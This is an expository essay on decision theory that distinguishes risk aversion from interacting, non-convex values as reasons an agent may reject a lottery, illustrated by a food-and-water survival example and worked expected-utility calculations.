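# Risk aversion and non-convex value: two reasons to reject a lottery

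## What does it mean to reject a mixed lottery?

In decision theory, a lottery is an option that yields one of several outcomes, each with a stated probability. An agent that cares about several things, such as food and water or its own welfare and other people's, will sometimes reject a lottery that offers more of each, on average, than the option it chooses. One possible explanation is that the agent is risk averse, meaning it prefers a certain, moderate amount of something to a gamble between a lot and a little. The other is that its values interact. For example, plenty of food is worth little without water, so a lottery that yields one or the other but never both is worth little, however large the average amounts are. Both kinds of agent reject the lottery, so that choice alone may not distinguish them.

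A small example about survival shows the problem well. It comes from the discussion website LessWrong, where Nisan (2013), in *A fungibility theorem*, argued that an agent with several values has reason to maximise a weighted sum of them. A commenter replied with a case in which that seemed a good way to die. Let F be an amount of food and W an amount of water, with anything above 1000 units of either counting as 1000. The number of days a person survives is

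0.001F + 0.001W + min(F, W),

where min(F, W) is the smaller of the two amounts. The scarcer good does nearly all the work. If water is short, another unit of food buys about a minute and a half of life.

Suppose the person can choose between (100, 100), meaning 100 units of food and 100 of water, and a coin flip between (1000, 0) and (0, 1000). The certain option gives 0.1 + 0.1 + 100 = 100.2 days. The flip gives 500 units of food and 500 of water on average, five times as much of each. But heads gives 1000 units of food and no water, which lasts 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 day, and tails also gives one day. Someone who wants to live longer should therefore take (100, 100). They should even prefer (1, 1) to the flip, since it lasts 1.002 days and the flip lasts exactly one.

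The same commenter also suggested an example that doesn't involve supplies. A person might want both themselves and everyone else to be happy, and might think either kind of happiness much less valuable without the other.

### Lotteries, averages and utility

An outcome is a full description of everything the agent cares about in how things turn out. In the survival case, a pair of numbers is enough to describe one. *VNM Theorem*, a LessWrong page on the mathematics of rational choice, defines a lottery as either a single outcome or an assignment of probabilities to a finite set of lotteries. A ticket whose prize is another ticket is therefore also a lottery, and in the standard theory only the final odds matter. A mixed lottery, also called a probability mixture, is one that could turn out in more than one way.

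The expected amount of a value in a lottery is the amount in each outcome times that outcome's probability, summed over all outcomes. For food in the coin flip, this is 0.5 × 1000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500. This is an average for the lottery as a whole, and nobody who takes the flip receives 500 units of food.

Expected utility comes from the same averaging, applied to a different number. A utility function u gives each outcome a score, and the expected utility of a lottery with outcomes o₁, …, oₙ and probabilities p₁, …, pₙ is

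EU = p₁u(o₁) + … + pₙu(oₙ).

An expected-utility agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose for now that the person's utility is the number of days survived. The flip then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, against 100.2 for the sure option, so refusing the flip needs no further justification. The calculation scores each outcome before averaging. This order matters, because averaging the goods first and then scoring the result would make the flip seem to be worth 501 days.

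Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, describes expected utility theory as the tool that neoclassical economists use to explain, predict and prescribe choices when the chooser knows the probabilities, and reviews the empirical and conceptual criticism it has drawn. Its main support is a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They showed that an agent whose preferences over lotteries meet a few conditions must behave as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function. The usual modern list has four:

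- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C. Nisan's example of a violation is a child who would rather be an astronaut than a mermaid, a dinosaur than an astronaut, and a mermaid than a dinosaur.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
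- Independence: replacing one part of a lottery with something better makes the whole lottery better, whatever the other parts are.

Conversely, any agent that maximises the expectation of some function satisfies all four axioms, and this is easier to prove. But as *A fungibility theorem* points out, most people break the axioms, and the theorem doesn't cover them.

Continuity also lets us assign utilities to outcomes. In the survival case, the worst outcome, (0, 0), gets a utility of 0, and the best, (1000, 1000), gets a utility of 1. For any outcome in between, there is a lottery between the best and the worst that the agent finds exactly as good, and the outcome's utility is the chance of the best in that lottery. For a person who maximises expected days, the best outcome is worth 1002 days and (100, 100) is worth 100.2, so (100, 100) gets a utility of 0.1. This person is indifferent between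 having 100 of each for sure and having a one-in-ten chance of 1000 of each and nothing otherwise.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Any two numbers would have worked as long as the better outcome got the larger one, but nothing else about the scale is arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes utility as "unique up to positive affine transformation", which means that we can multiply every score by the same positive number and add the same constant to each without changing any choice. Multiplying changes the unit, like counting hours instead of days, and adding a constant moves the zero point.

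Squaring the days, by contrast, can change the ranking of lotteries, even though it preserves the ranking of sure outcomes because more days still score higher. Suppose an agent can choose between 60 days for certain and an even chance of 100 days or none. The certain option has the higher expected number of days (60 against 50), but the gamble has the higher expected value of days squared (5000 against 3600). Two agents can therefore agree about every sure outcome and disagree about lotteries. Economists often call an agent's ranking of sure outcomes its tastes, and tastes alone don't determine its attitude to risk.

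Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities to be objective chances (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, entry on expected utility), but the formalism works just as well with degrees of belief. The difference doesn't matter here because the coin is fair.

### A lottery is not a blend

Independence is the axiom that people dispute. It requires that, for any lotteries A, B and C and any probability p above zero, the agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C". The rationale is that the choice between A and B matters only if C does not come up, and in that case the agent is left with A or B and already knows which it prefers.

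The worth of one thing can depend on what comes with it, as with the food and water, and this can make that reasoning look suspicious. But von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that the alternatives in a mixture are mutually exclusive, so they cannot complement each other. *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, by Fishburn and Wakker, gives the example of a left shoe, which is worth more to someone who has the right one. A ticket that pays either a left shoe or a right shoe never makes a pair. The economist Paul Samuelson, who had hesitated over independence before 1950, wrote that brooding on the words "mutually-exclusive" had brought him round. Von Neumann and Morgenstern never wrote the independence axiom down, and the paper traces the confusion this caused until 1952, when Edmond Malinvaud noticed that their mathematical setup already contained it. They had mixed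 whole classes of equally good lotteries, which makes sense only if swapping a lottery for an equally good one changes nothing.

So someone can satisfy the independence axiom and still care about food and water jointly. The two goods complement each other within a single outcome, where the same person has both, whereas the axiom concerns what happens across outcomes, only one of which will occur.

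A lottery differs from a blend, which is a sure outcome containing the average amount of each good. A note on the axiom by A. Charnes and Alan Manne, in the October 1952 issue of *Econometrica*, has this contrast in its title, "The Strong Independence Assumption--Gasoline Blends and Probability Mixtures" (Econometric Society, 1952). Two grades of petrol poured into one tank make a third fuel, which may run better or worse than either, whereas an even chance of one grade or the other leaves the driver with one of the original two.

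| Option | Average food | Average water | Expected days |
|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 100) for sure | 100 | 100 | 100.2 |
| Coin flip: (1000, 0) or (0, 1000) | 500 | 500 | 1 |
| The blend: (500, 500) for sure | 500 | 500 | 501 |

The flip and its blend have identical averages and differ by 500 days. The axioms don't limit how good a blend can be compared with the extremes it lies between, but they do require a lottery to rank no higher than its better component and no lower than its worse one. Suppose the agent likes A at least as much as B. A coin flip between A and A is just A. Replacing one A with B gives a flip between A and B, which by independence is no better than A. Replacing the other A gives B, which by independence is no better than the flip. The same result follows from the algebra, because the utility of a mixture is p·EU(A) + (1 − p)·EU(B), a weighted average that cannot fall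 outside the range between EU(A) and EU(B).

### Two ways to turn a lottery down

"The agent rejected the lottery" can describe two quite different choices, depending on what the agent took instead.

An agent that rejects a mixed lottery may have chosen a sure intermediate outcome instead, as when a person picks (100, 100) over the coin flip. For each good, 100 lies between 0 and 1000, but the flip could not have produced (100, 100). An expected-utility agent can make this choice. The flip's expected utility is limited by the utilities of its two possible outcomes, here 1 day each. Because (100, 100) is not one of those outcomes, it can be better by any amount.

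Rejecting a lottery can also mean preferring each of its possible outcomes to the lottery itself. Someone who rejects the coin flip in this sense would rather have 1000 units of food for certain than the flip, and would also rather have 1000 units of water for certain, even though these are the flip's only possible outcomes. An expected-utility agent never does this, because a lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, and those utilities can't all be higher than their own average. The person in the survival case is indifferent between the flip and either outcome, since all three are worth one day. If tails gave only 400 units of water, worth 0.4 days, the flip would be worth 0.7 days, and the person would prefer the food to the flip and the flip to the water.

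The two refusals need separate explanations, though they are easy to confuse because in both the agent passes up a gamble for something certain. *Mixture Symmetry and Quadratic Utility* (Chew, Epstein and Segal, 1991) treats an agent's attitude to risk as conceptually distinct from its attitude to randomising between equally good lotteries. In the paper, "betweenness" is the rule that a mixture of two equally good lotteries is exactly as good as either. This rule is weaker than independence, but people still violate it. A 1976 experiment by Coombs and Huang, which the paper cites, found violations at a rate of 45 per cent. Of these, 41 per cent fitted a dislike of the mixture and the rest a liking for it, so the evidence does not firmly favour either attitude. The violations do mean that "never" applies to expected-utility agents and not to everyone.

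Someone might reject the lottery because they hate the suspense of a coin flip and count "food, after a nervous wait" as a worse outcome than "food". The discussion under *A fungibility theorem* covered the opposite case, in which someone would rather toss a coin for the last piece of candy than simply give it to Alice or to Bob. One participant pointed out that if outcomes are entire histories of the world, giving Alice the candy after a fair toss is a different outcome from just giving it to her, so expected utility can accommodate the preference. That is true, but it changes the lottery, because simply giving Alice the candy is no longer one of its possible outcomes. The participants set the matter aside by stipulating that the agent doesn't care about the coin, and the food-and-water case needs the same stipulation.

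The refusal is permissible. The person prefers a sure intermediate outcome to the flip, ranks the flip level with each of its parts, and satisfies all four axioms. But a utility function shows only that the flip ranks low, not why. One reply in the discussion treated the case as risk aversion, which could be removed by rescaling each good so that the agent would no longer mind gambling with it. "I didn't say anything about risk aversion," the commenter answered. A person who turns down an average of 500 units of food and 500 of water may be unwilling to gamble with food or with water, or may refuse because neither is much use without the other.

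## When is the refusal risk aversion over a single quantity?

Suppose someone is certain to keep their 1000 units of water, so only food is at stake. They can take 50 units of food for sure or a gamble with an even chance of 0 or 100. If they take the 50, risk aversion is the obvious explanation. Stefánsson and Bradley (2019), in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, call an agent risk averse about a good if, for every amount, it prefers that amount for sure to any gamble with the same average. The survival formula does not imply this preference. With that much water, each unit of food adds the same 1.001 days, so a person who maximises expected days would be indifferent between the 50 and the gamble.

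### Concave utility

In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli explained this kind of caution by supposing that each extra unit of a good matters less than the one before. *What's in a u?* (Alaoui and Penta, 2025) illustrates the idea with a choice between a billion dollars for sure and an even chance of two billion or nothing. The sure billion looks better because what the first billion buys matters far more than what the second buys.

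A graph of utility against money then rises more and more slowly, a shape that mathematicians call concave. If we join two points on a concave curve with a straight line, the line never goes above the curve. The expected utility of a gamble between two amounts is the height of the line at the average amount, and the utility of the average for sure is the height of the curve at the same place. In symbols, for a concave u and a random amount X,

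E[u(X)] ≤ u(E[X]),

where E stands for the average. This is Jensen's inequality, and it holds for any number of outcomes. The implication also runs the other way: an expected-utility agent that always prefers the average must have a concave utility function.

Suppose an agent with utility u(x) = √x holds a gamble with an even chance of 0 or 100. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, while getting its average, 50, for sure has a utility of about 7.07. A sure 25 also has a utility of 5, so the agent would swap the gamble for any sure amount above 25 and keep it if offered less. Economists call 25 the gamble's certainty equivalent. The average minus the certainty equivalent is the risk premium, which HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* describes as the most that an agent would give up to avoid the risk. Here it is 50 − 25 = 25, or half the average.

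It's useful to have a measure of how risk averse an agent is at a given point. The second derivative u″ tells us how sharply the curve bends, but it won't do by itself, because doubling every utility doubles u″ without changing any choice. Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, and the economist Kenneth Arrow divided it by the slope:

A(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x).

The doubling now cancels. If an agent has x and faces a small gamble with mean zero and variance σ², the agent's risk premium is approximately ½σ²A(x).

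For the square root, A(x) = 1/(2x), which is 0.01 at x = 50. An even chance of gaining or losing 10 has a variance of 100, so the formula gives a premium of 0.5, and the exact figure is 0.505. For the gamble between 0 and 100, the variance is 2500 and the formula gives 12.5, only half the true premium. The approximation is for small risks, but the coefficient can also be used to compare agents facing large ones. If one agent has a higher coefficient than another at every amount, its premium for any gamble is also higher, a result that Cox and Sadiraj restate and extend in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*. The coefficient can also change as the agent gets richer. At x = 500, the square-root agent's premium for the same gamble of plus or minus 10 is only about 0.05.

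### The rescaling step

The square-root agent looks cautious when we count units of food or dollars, x, but it is neutral about gambles over s = √x. The gamble between 0 and 100 units is an even chance of s = 0 or s = 10, with an average of 5. The agent finds it exactly as good as s = 5 for sure, which is the same 25 units as before.

If an expected-utility agent cares about only one quantity, we can always rescale that quantity so that the agent is risk neutral in it. To do this, we replace each amount x with its utility, u(x). The agent ranks gambles by the average of u, so it is risk neutral in the new quantity. The replacement loses nothing that matters to the agent, because two amounts get the same number only if the agent is indifferent between them. So the LessWrong commenter who proposed rescaling food until the person no longer minded gambling with it was right when food is considered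 on its own.

In a sense, the result is too easy. We derived the utilities from the agent's choices between gambles and chose their scale to make the agent risk-neutral in utility, so the agent can't be risk-averse over utility.

### What is the average temperature?

If an agent is risk averse on one scale and neutral on another, which scale should we use? Aumann (2016), in *A Conceptual Foundation for the Theory of Risk Aversion*, considers an office worker who prefers a room at 40°F for certain to a fair gamble between 30°F and 60°F, even though the gamble's average is 45°F. Whether this counts as risk aversion doesn't depend on the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, since converting only moves the zero and changes the size of the units. But there is no obvious reason why comfort should be linear in temperature.

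Two valid measures of the same thing can disagree about whether a choice is risk averse if they are not linearly related. Suppose a car will get either 20 or 60 miles per gallon, with equal chances. The average is 40, so a buyer who prefers a car that certainly gets 35 seems risk averse. But the first car will use either 5 or 1.67 gallons per 100 miles. That averages 3.33 gallons, or 30 miles per gallon, so by this measure the buyer has simply chosen the more economical car.

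Arrow and Pratt avoided the problem by working with money and the market value of goods, which, as Aumann points out, leaves out temperature, health, love and pain. He also asks why, even for money, the average should be the benchmark, so that a fair gamble between $100 and $200 "should" be worth $150. People's own valuations can't justify that figure, since economists assume that most people don't value the gamble at $150. Aumann's own solution takes its scale from the agent's trade-offs between several goods, so it isn't available when there is only one. With one good, whether someone is risk averse about food depends on the units in which food is measured.

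### Dislike of risk, or diminishing value?

People who agree to count in dollars may still disagree about what a concave utility function means. Bernoulli read it as describing how much each extra dollar is worth to the agent. The economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage took it to represent only the agent's attitude to gambles. Menahem Yaari complained in 1987 that expected utility theory ties the value of extra money to the attitude to gambles, although the two are "horses of different colors".

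The difference affects how we describe ordinary choices. Aumann imagines a retired woman living comfortably on her savings who turns down an even chance of tripling them or losing everything. Losing her savings would be a disaster and tripling them might do little for her, so even someone with no dislike of risk could refuse. In standard economic language, she is still risk averse.

In *Risk aversion as a problem of conjoint measurement*, Hansson (1988) makes the same complaint in a dialogue. A decision analyst offers a gambler who wants a new book either one copy for sure or an even chance of two copies or none. The gambler takes the sure copy, and does so again when the analyst raises the two copies to three. The analyst concludes that he must be risk averse, because he turned down an average of one and a half copies for one. The gambler replies that he likes taking risks, but that a second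 or third copy is practically useless to him. If the first copy is worth 1 and the others nothing, the gamble is worth half as much as the sure copy.

The strongest reply is that a utility function is only a record of choices. If dislike of risk and diminishing value lead to the same choices, one concave curve represents both, and the theory has nothing further to get right. I think this reply works if we only want to summarize what people choose. Stefánsson and Bradley object that we usually also want to explain choices, for example by saying that the gambler kept the sure copy because of how he values books, and to advise people who haven't chosen yet. They concede, however, that Hansson's objection may be literally meaningless unless someone can measure utility without assuming von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory.

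Alaoui and Penta argue that one can do this and still keep expected utility. They measure the value of money against an imagined second good. The value of this good adds to the value of money, and having more of it never changes which monetary gambles the agent prefers. Let f(m) be the amount of this good that the agent finds as valuable as m dollars. Then the utility of money must be g(f(m)), where g is either a straight line or an exponential curve with a constant Arrow-Pratt coefficient α. The function f represents the value of money, and α represents what they call the attitude to "pure risk". For example, someone for whom every dollar is equally valuable would still price an even chance of $0 or $100 at $25 if α were about 0.024. The second good is hypothetical, though, and the method doesn't work without it.

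### Weighting the probabilities

The philosopher Lara Buchak separates the two attitudes in another way. In her risk-weighted expected utility theory, published in 2013, an agent has a utility function, a probability function and a third function, r, which represents its attitude to risk. Here r(0) = 0, r(1) = 1, and r never decreases. If a gamble yields a better outcome with probability p and a worse one otherwise, its value is

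u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)].

The agent starts with what it is sure to get and adds the possible improvement, weighted by r(p). With more than two outcomes, it works upwards from the worst and weights each improvement by r of the probability of doing at least that well. When r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility.

Stefánsson and Bradley illustrate the theory with Ann and Bob, who have the same beliefs and value money in the same way. Ann will pay up to $5 for an even chance of $10, but Bob will pay only up to $3. If both value money linearly, Ann has r(0.5) = 0.5 and Bob has r(0.5) = 0.3. An expected-utility theorist would have to say that they differ in their beliefs or in how they value the prizes.

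Buchak's theory also allows a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a lottery with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. No expected-utility agent has both preferences, because both choices depend on whether a 0.01 chance of $1 million instead of nothing is worth more than a 0.1 chance of $5 million instead of $1 million. But in Buchak's theory, if r(p) = p² and $5 million is twice as good as $1 million, the sure million scores 1 and the lottery scores 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901. In the second choice, the 10 per cent chance of $5 million scores 2 × 0.1² = 0.02, and the 11 per cent chance of $1 million scores 0.11² = 0.0121.

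Buchak maintains that r is neither a belief nor a desire, but a measure of how an agent "structures the potential realizations of some of his aims". Stefánsson and Bradley find this hard to accept. Bob would rather have $5 than a bet that pays $5 on average, and he will turn down bets and hedge the ones he has to get what he prefers. That looks like trying to make the world fit a desire. They also object that the theory can't explain why people will pay more to bet on a coin they know to be fair than on one that has either two heads or two tails, when they think heads equally likely on both. Some readers may count that in Buchak's favour, since the preference might be irrational. Bottomley and Williamson (2023), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, reject both expected utility and Buchak's alternative as inadequate accounts of how to handle risk.

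### Caring about chances

In Stefánsson and Bradley's theory, agents have desires about chances as well as about goods. An agent might value modest sums of money linearly and still refuse to swap $50 for a half chance of $100, because it finds the chance less desirable. Desires about chances can differ from one good to another, so a professional gambler can be risk-neutral about money in the casino and very cautious about his health.

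A defender of expected utility can reply that this makes chances matter in the wrong way. Once you have the $100, you can buy the same things with it whether your chance of winning was 50 per cent or 90 per cent. Stefánsson and Bradley call indifference to the earlier chance "chance neutrality", and argue that it is a claim about what to value, so consistency alone can't require it. The defender could also count the chance as part of the outcome, as one participant in the LessWrong discussion did with the toss for the candy. Expected utility would then still apply, but "$100 after a 50 per cent chance" and "$100 after a 90 per cent chance" would be different prizes, and the gamble would no longer be over a single quantity.

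So what can we learn from an agent that prices an even chance of 0 or 100 at 25? It might have square-root utility. It might also have linear utility and r(p) = p², since 0 + 0.5² × 100 = 25. Or it might value money linearly and find a half chance of $100 a quarter as desirable as $100. A single choice can't decide between these accounts, and neither can a whole series of choices if every gamble offers 100 or nothing. The square-root agent values a chance p of 100 at (10p)², which is the same as the other agent's 100p². They come apart only when the worse outcome is more than zero:

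| Gamble | Certainty equivalent with square-root utility | Certainty equivalent with linear utility and r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with probability 0.5, otherwise 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 100 with probability 0.25, otherwise 0 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 200 with probability 0.5, otherwise 100 | 145.7 | 125 |

The rescaling step also fails for the agent with r(p) = p². Suppose a new scale made this agent risk-neutral, with 0 scoring 0 and 100 scoring 1. The agent values an even chance of 0 or 100 at 25, so 25 would have to score 1/2. It values an even chance of 0 or 25 at 6.25, which would score 1/4, and an even chance of 25 or 100 at 43.75, which would score 3/4. It values an even chance of 6.25 or 43.75 at 15.625, so 15.625 would also have to score 1/2. But the agent prefers 25 to 15.625, so no such scale exists. Even with one quantity, rescaling is guaranteed to work only if the agent maximizes expected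 utility.

### Small bets and large ones

Concave utility has particular trouble explaining risk aversion over small stakes. Many people would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. Explaining this by the diminishing value of wealth has consequences for larger bets, as the economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000. According to Safra and Segal's account of his result in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* (2006), an expected-utility agent that refuses this bet at every level of wealth below $300,000 must also refuse, at $290,000, an even chance of losing $2,000 or gaining $12 million. They note that Hansson had made a similar claim earlier, without detailed figures. On his blog, Gelman (2014) quotes a commenter who complains that Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, deserves the credit.

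Cox and Sadiraj give a derivation that uses little more than Jensen's flattening curve. Suppose the agent refuses the bet at every wealth w above $100. Then the next $110 must add no more utility than the last $100 did. Because the utility curve flattens as wealth rises, the next $110 adds at least 110 times the slope at w + 110, and the last $100 added at most 100 times the slope at w − 100. So the slope must fall to 10/11 of its value or less every time wealth rises by $210. After 100 such steps, when the agent is $21,000 richer, an extra dollar adds less than a ten-thousandth of the utility it added at the start.

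If the slope of utility at current wealth is 1, any gain adds at most 210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 2310 to utility. Each $210 step down is steeper than the last by a factor of at least 1.1, so losing $1,680 (eight steps) lowers utility by at least 210 × (1 + 1.1 + … + 1.1⁷), or about 2401. The agent must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $1,680 or winning any amount, however large.

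Safra and Segal find that an agent that refuses the small bet across a $20,000 range of wealth must refuse, at the bottom of that range, an even chance of losing $3,450 or winning $10 million. The agent need not refuse the small bet at every level of wealth, which perhaps nobody does. They extend similar results to many alternatives to expected utility, although an agent with linear utility and weighted probabilities can avoid them. With r(p) = p², for example, the agent refuses to risk $100 for $110 but will risk $1,680 for anything over $5,040.

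Cox and Sadiraj reply that Rabin's argument applies only when utility depends on total wealth. The axioms also allow the prizes to be gains and losses. Cox and Sadiraj construct a utility function for income under which an agent needs a gain of about $149 to offset an even chance of losing $100, and about $3,411 to offset a loss of $1,680. This agent refuses Rabin's small bet at every level of wealth but has no absurd attitude to the large one. I think this is a good defence of expected utility, but it no longer explains the refusal by the diminishing value of wealth. It also means that wealth can't affect how an agent gambles. To allow for that effect, Cox and Sadiraj let utility depend on initial wealth and income separately, which makes each outcome a pair of quantities.

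## What does "non-convex" mean when several values are at stake?

When each outcome is a pair of quantities, an agent may refuse a gamble even though it doesn't mind gambling with either quantity alone. Suppose its utility is the product xy, where x and y are the amounts of two values. If y is fixed at 5, utility is 5x, which is linear in x, so the agent is indifferent between 5 units of x for sure and an even chance of 1 or 9. The same is true of y when x is fixed, so the agent is risk neutral about each value alone.

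But suppose we offer it an even chance of (9, 1) or (1, 9). We'll call this the crossed lottery, since one value is high when the other is low. Both outcomes have a utility of 9, so the lottery is worth 9. The blend is (5, 5), which is worth 25. The agent would even take a sure (3.1, 3.1) over the lottery, although the lottery averages 5 of each value.

This happens because the values interact, so the worth of an increase in one depends on how much there is of the other. Raising x from 1 to 9 adds 8 to the product xy if y is 1, and 72 if y is 9. Economists call two goods complements when having more of one makes the other more useful, and substitutes when it makes the other less useful.

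We can isolate the interaction by comparing the crossed lottery with an aligned lottery, which is an even chance of (9, 9) or (1, 1). In both lotteries, x is equally likely to be 9 or 1, and so is y. They differ only in whether the high amounts come together. Suppose an agent's utility is additive, meaning that it has the form f(x) + g(y). Both lotteries then have the expected utility

½f(9) + ½f(1) + ½g(9) + ½g(1),

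so the agent is indifferent between them, whatever the shapes of f and g. The product agent is far from indifferent. It values the aligned lottery at (81 + 1)/2 = 41, which is more than the 25 it assigns to a sure (5, 5). So it happily gambles when the two values rise and fall together, and refuses when they move in opposite directions.

In the discussion of *A fungibility theorem*, the LessWrong participant who had diagnosed the food-and-water case as risk aversion changed their mind after considering a product like this one. They agreed that more of every value on average need not be an improvement, even for someone whose utility is linear in each value with the others fixed. In an edit, they withdrew part of this concession. They thought judging lotteries by the averages still made sense if the values were independent, which food and water are not because both serve survival.

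### The minimum mixes both reasons

The survival formula relies mostly on min(F, W), and the minimum is a less clean example than the product. With y at 5, the utility min(x, y) rises by one for each unit of x only until x reaches 5. An even chance of 1 or 9 units of x gives a utility of 1 or 5, which averages 3, while 5 units for sure give 5. An agent with this utility is therefore risk averse about x when y is fixed and certain. It also refuses the crossed lottery, which has a utility of 1, in favor of the blend, which has a utility of 5, but it does so because of both risk aversion and non-convex value.

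The commenter who proposed the survival case pointed out that a person without water gains the same from every unit of food. So does a person with 1000 units of water. With amounts of water in between, the gains are uneven. Someone with 100 units of water gains 1.001 days from each unit of food up to 100 and only 0.001 days from each unit after that. They should prefer 100 units of food for sure, which gives 100.2 days, to an even chance of 0 or 200 units, which gives about 50.2 days on average.

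Another participant suggested that a person with 3 units of water and no food would presumably prefer 3 units of food to a 50% chance of 7. The commenter replied that this depends on the formula for survival. If days of survival equal the smaller of the two amounts, the sure food gives 3 days and the gamble gives an average of 1.5. If they equal the product, the sure food gives 9 days and the gamble averages 10.5, so the person should gamble.

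In *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, Keeney (1971) introduced terms for this difference. Conditional risk aversion is an agent's aversion to gambles over one value while the others stay fixed. Risk independence holds when that aversion is the same at all fixed levels of the other values. The minimum agent violates risk independence because it is neutral about a gamble between 1 and 9 units of x when y is 10, but averse to it when y is 5. The product agent satisfies risk independence because it has no conditional risk aversion at any positive level of y. Values can therefore interact even when risk independence holds.

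### Convex utility functions

The commenter called the survival formula "non-convex", meaning something like "not a weighted sum". The contrast was with a "convex combination" of the values, which is an average with fixed, non-negative weights that add up to one. Decision theorists and economists also apply "convex" to utility functions, tastes and rankings of lotteries, and these uses can have opposite implications.

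A utility function u is convex if, for any outcomes a and b and any λ between 0 and 1,

u(λa + (1 − λ)b) ≤ λu(a) + (1 − λ)u(b).

The left side is the utility of a blend, and the right side is the expected utility of a lottery that yields a with probability λ and b otherwise. So an expected-utility agent finds some lottery worse than its average exactly when u is not convex. If u is also continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps, then at least one of these lotteries is a 50-50 coin flip.

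This makes non-convexity a broad category. An agent with the additive utility √x + √y is risk averse about each value, and the values don't interact. It values the crossed and aligned lotteries at 4 each and a sure (5, 5) at about 4.47, so it refuses both lotteries. The product agent refuses only the crossed one, but its utility function isn't convex either. Risk aversion over a single quantity is one source of non-convexity and interaction between values is another. Risk aversion is therefore not an alternative to having a non-convex utility function, and it is more useful to ask where the non-convexity comes from.

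Interaction can produce it in either direction. Imagine a hospital with two backup generators that fail independently, one working with probability x/10 and the other with probability y/10. If either is enough to keep the lights on, the chance of having power, in per cent, is

10(x + y) − xy.

This is also linear in each value when the other is fixed. The crossed lottery gives a 91 per cent chance of power, a sure (5, 5) gives 75 per cent, and the aligned lottery gives 59 per cent. A hospital that wants the best chance of power should accept the crossed lottery and refuse the aligned one. If it needed both generators, the chance of full power would be xy per cent, the product again, and it should accept the aligned lottery and refuse the crossed one.

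In both versions, one lottery exceeds the blend by 16 points and the other falls short by 16. This gain and loss are equal for any utility function that is linear in each value separately. Either kind of interaction therefore makes some lottery worse than its average, even without risk aversion about x or y.

### Convex tastes

When economists call preferences convex, they are usually talking about sure outcomes. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, motivate the idea with five political candidates arranged from left to right in the order D, A, C, B, E. If someone who cares only about left-right position prefers A to B, we would expect them also to prefer C to B, because going part of the way towards something better should be an improvement. We couldn't tell from this whether they prefer A or C.

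Economists call tastes over bundles of two goods convex if, whenever a is at least as good as b, every blend of a and b is also at least as good as b. The product and the minimum both satisfy this definition. For example, both agents find (9, 1) and (1, 9) equally good and prefer (5, 5) to either. So the utility that the LessWrong commenter called non-convex expresses convex tastes in the economists' sense.

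The two uses clash because they refer to different sets. In geometry, a set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A utility function is convex when the region above its graph is a convex set. Tastes are convex when, for every bundle, the bundles at least as good as it form a convex set.

Convex tastes affect which trades an agent will accept. Starting from (1, 9), the product agent would give up 4.5 units of y for a second unit of x, then 1.5 for a third and 0.75 for a fourth. As x becomes plentiful and y scarce, the agent gives up less y for each additional unit of x. Osborne and Rubinstein show that if an agent has convex tastes and always wants more of each good, this amount falls or stays the same as x increases and y decreases.

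They also prove that a concave utility function always represents convex tastes. The converse is false. Their counterexample is the square of the minimum, which ranks sure bundles exactly as the minimum does but is not concave. The two functions can rank lotteries differently, however. With min(x, y), the aligned lottery and a sure (5, 5) are both worth 5. With the square, the lottery is worth 41 and the sure bundle 25, so the agent takes the lottery.

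Yet both agents refuse the crossed lottery, and so would any expected-utility agent with these tastes. The outcomes (9, 1) and (1, 9) are equally good, so the lottery is exactly as good as either one. Whether the blend is better therefore depends only on how the agent ranks three sure bundles, not on its attitude to risk. In the aligned lottery, one outcome is much better than the other, so tastes alone don't determine how the lottery compares with the blend.

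Economists might still associate convex tastes with risk aversion, because a gamble over one good can be treated as a bundle of several. *The State-Preference Approach*, another page on the HET Website, explains how to do this by treating "ice cream when it is raining" and "ice cream when it is sunny" as different commodities. Similarly, we can put food-if-heads on one axis and food-if-tails on the other. An agent with square-root utility prefers (50, 50) to (100, 0), and its tastes over these pairs are convex. An agent that loves risk has non-convex tastes over them.

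The curves an economist draws for a cautious gambler look like the curves for someone who wants both food and water. But if the coin is fair, the gambler's expected utility is ½√h + ½√t, where h and t are the payoffs on heads and tails. The two terms are simply added, so the size of one payoff doesn't affect how much utility the other contributes.

### Convexity in the probabilities

The remaining use of "convex" concerns mixing the chances of outcomes instead of the outcomes themselves. In *Quasi-convexity in mixtures for generalized rank-dependent functions*, Wang and Wu (2022) call a measure of lotteries convex in mixtures if a mixture's score is never higher than the weighted average of its parts' scores. The expected utility of a mixture always equals that average, so expected utility is linear in mixtures, whatever the shape of u.

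Variance, a measure of how spread out a gamble is, is convex in outcomes but concave in mixtures. Getting 0 for sure and getting 10 for sure both have zero variance. Averaging the two outcomes gives 5 for sure, which also has zero variance, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives a variance of 25. Wang and Wu explain that diversification reduces variability, while rolling a die to choose between two models increases it.

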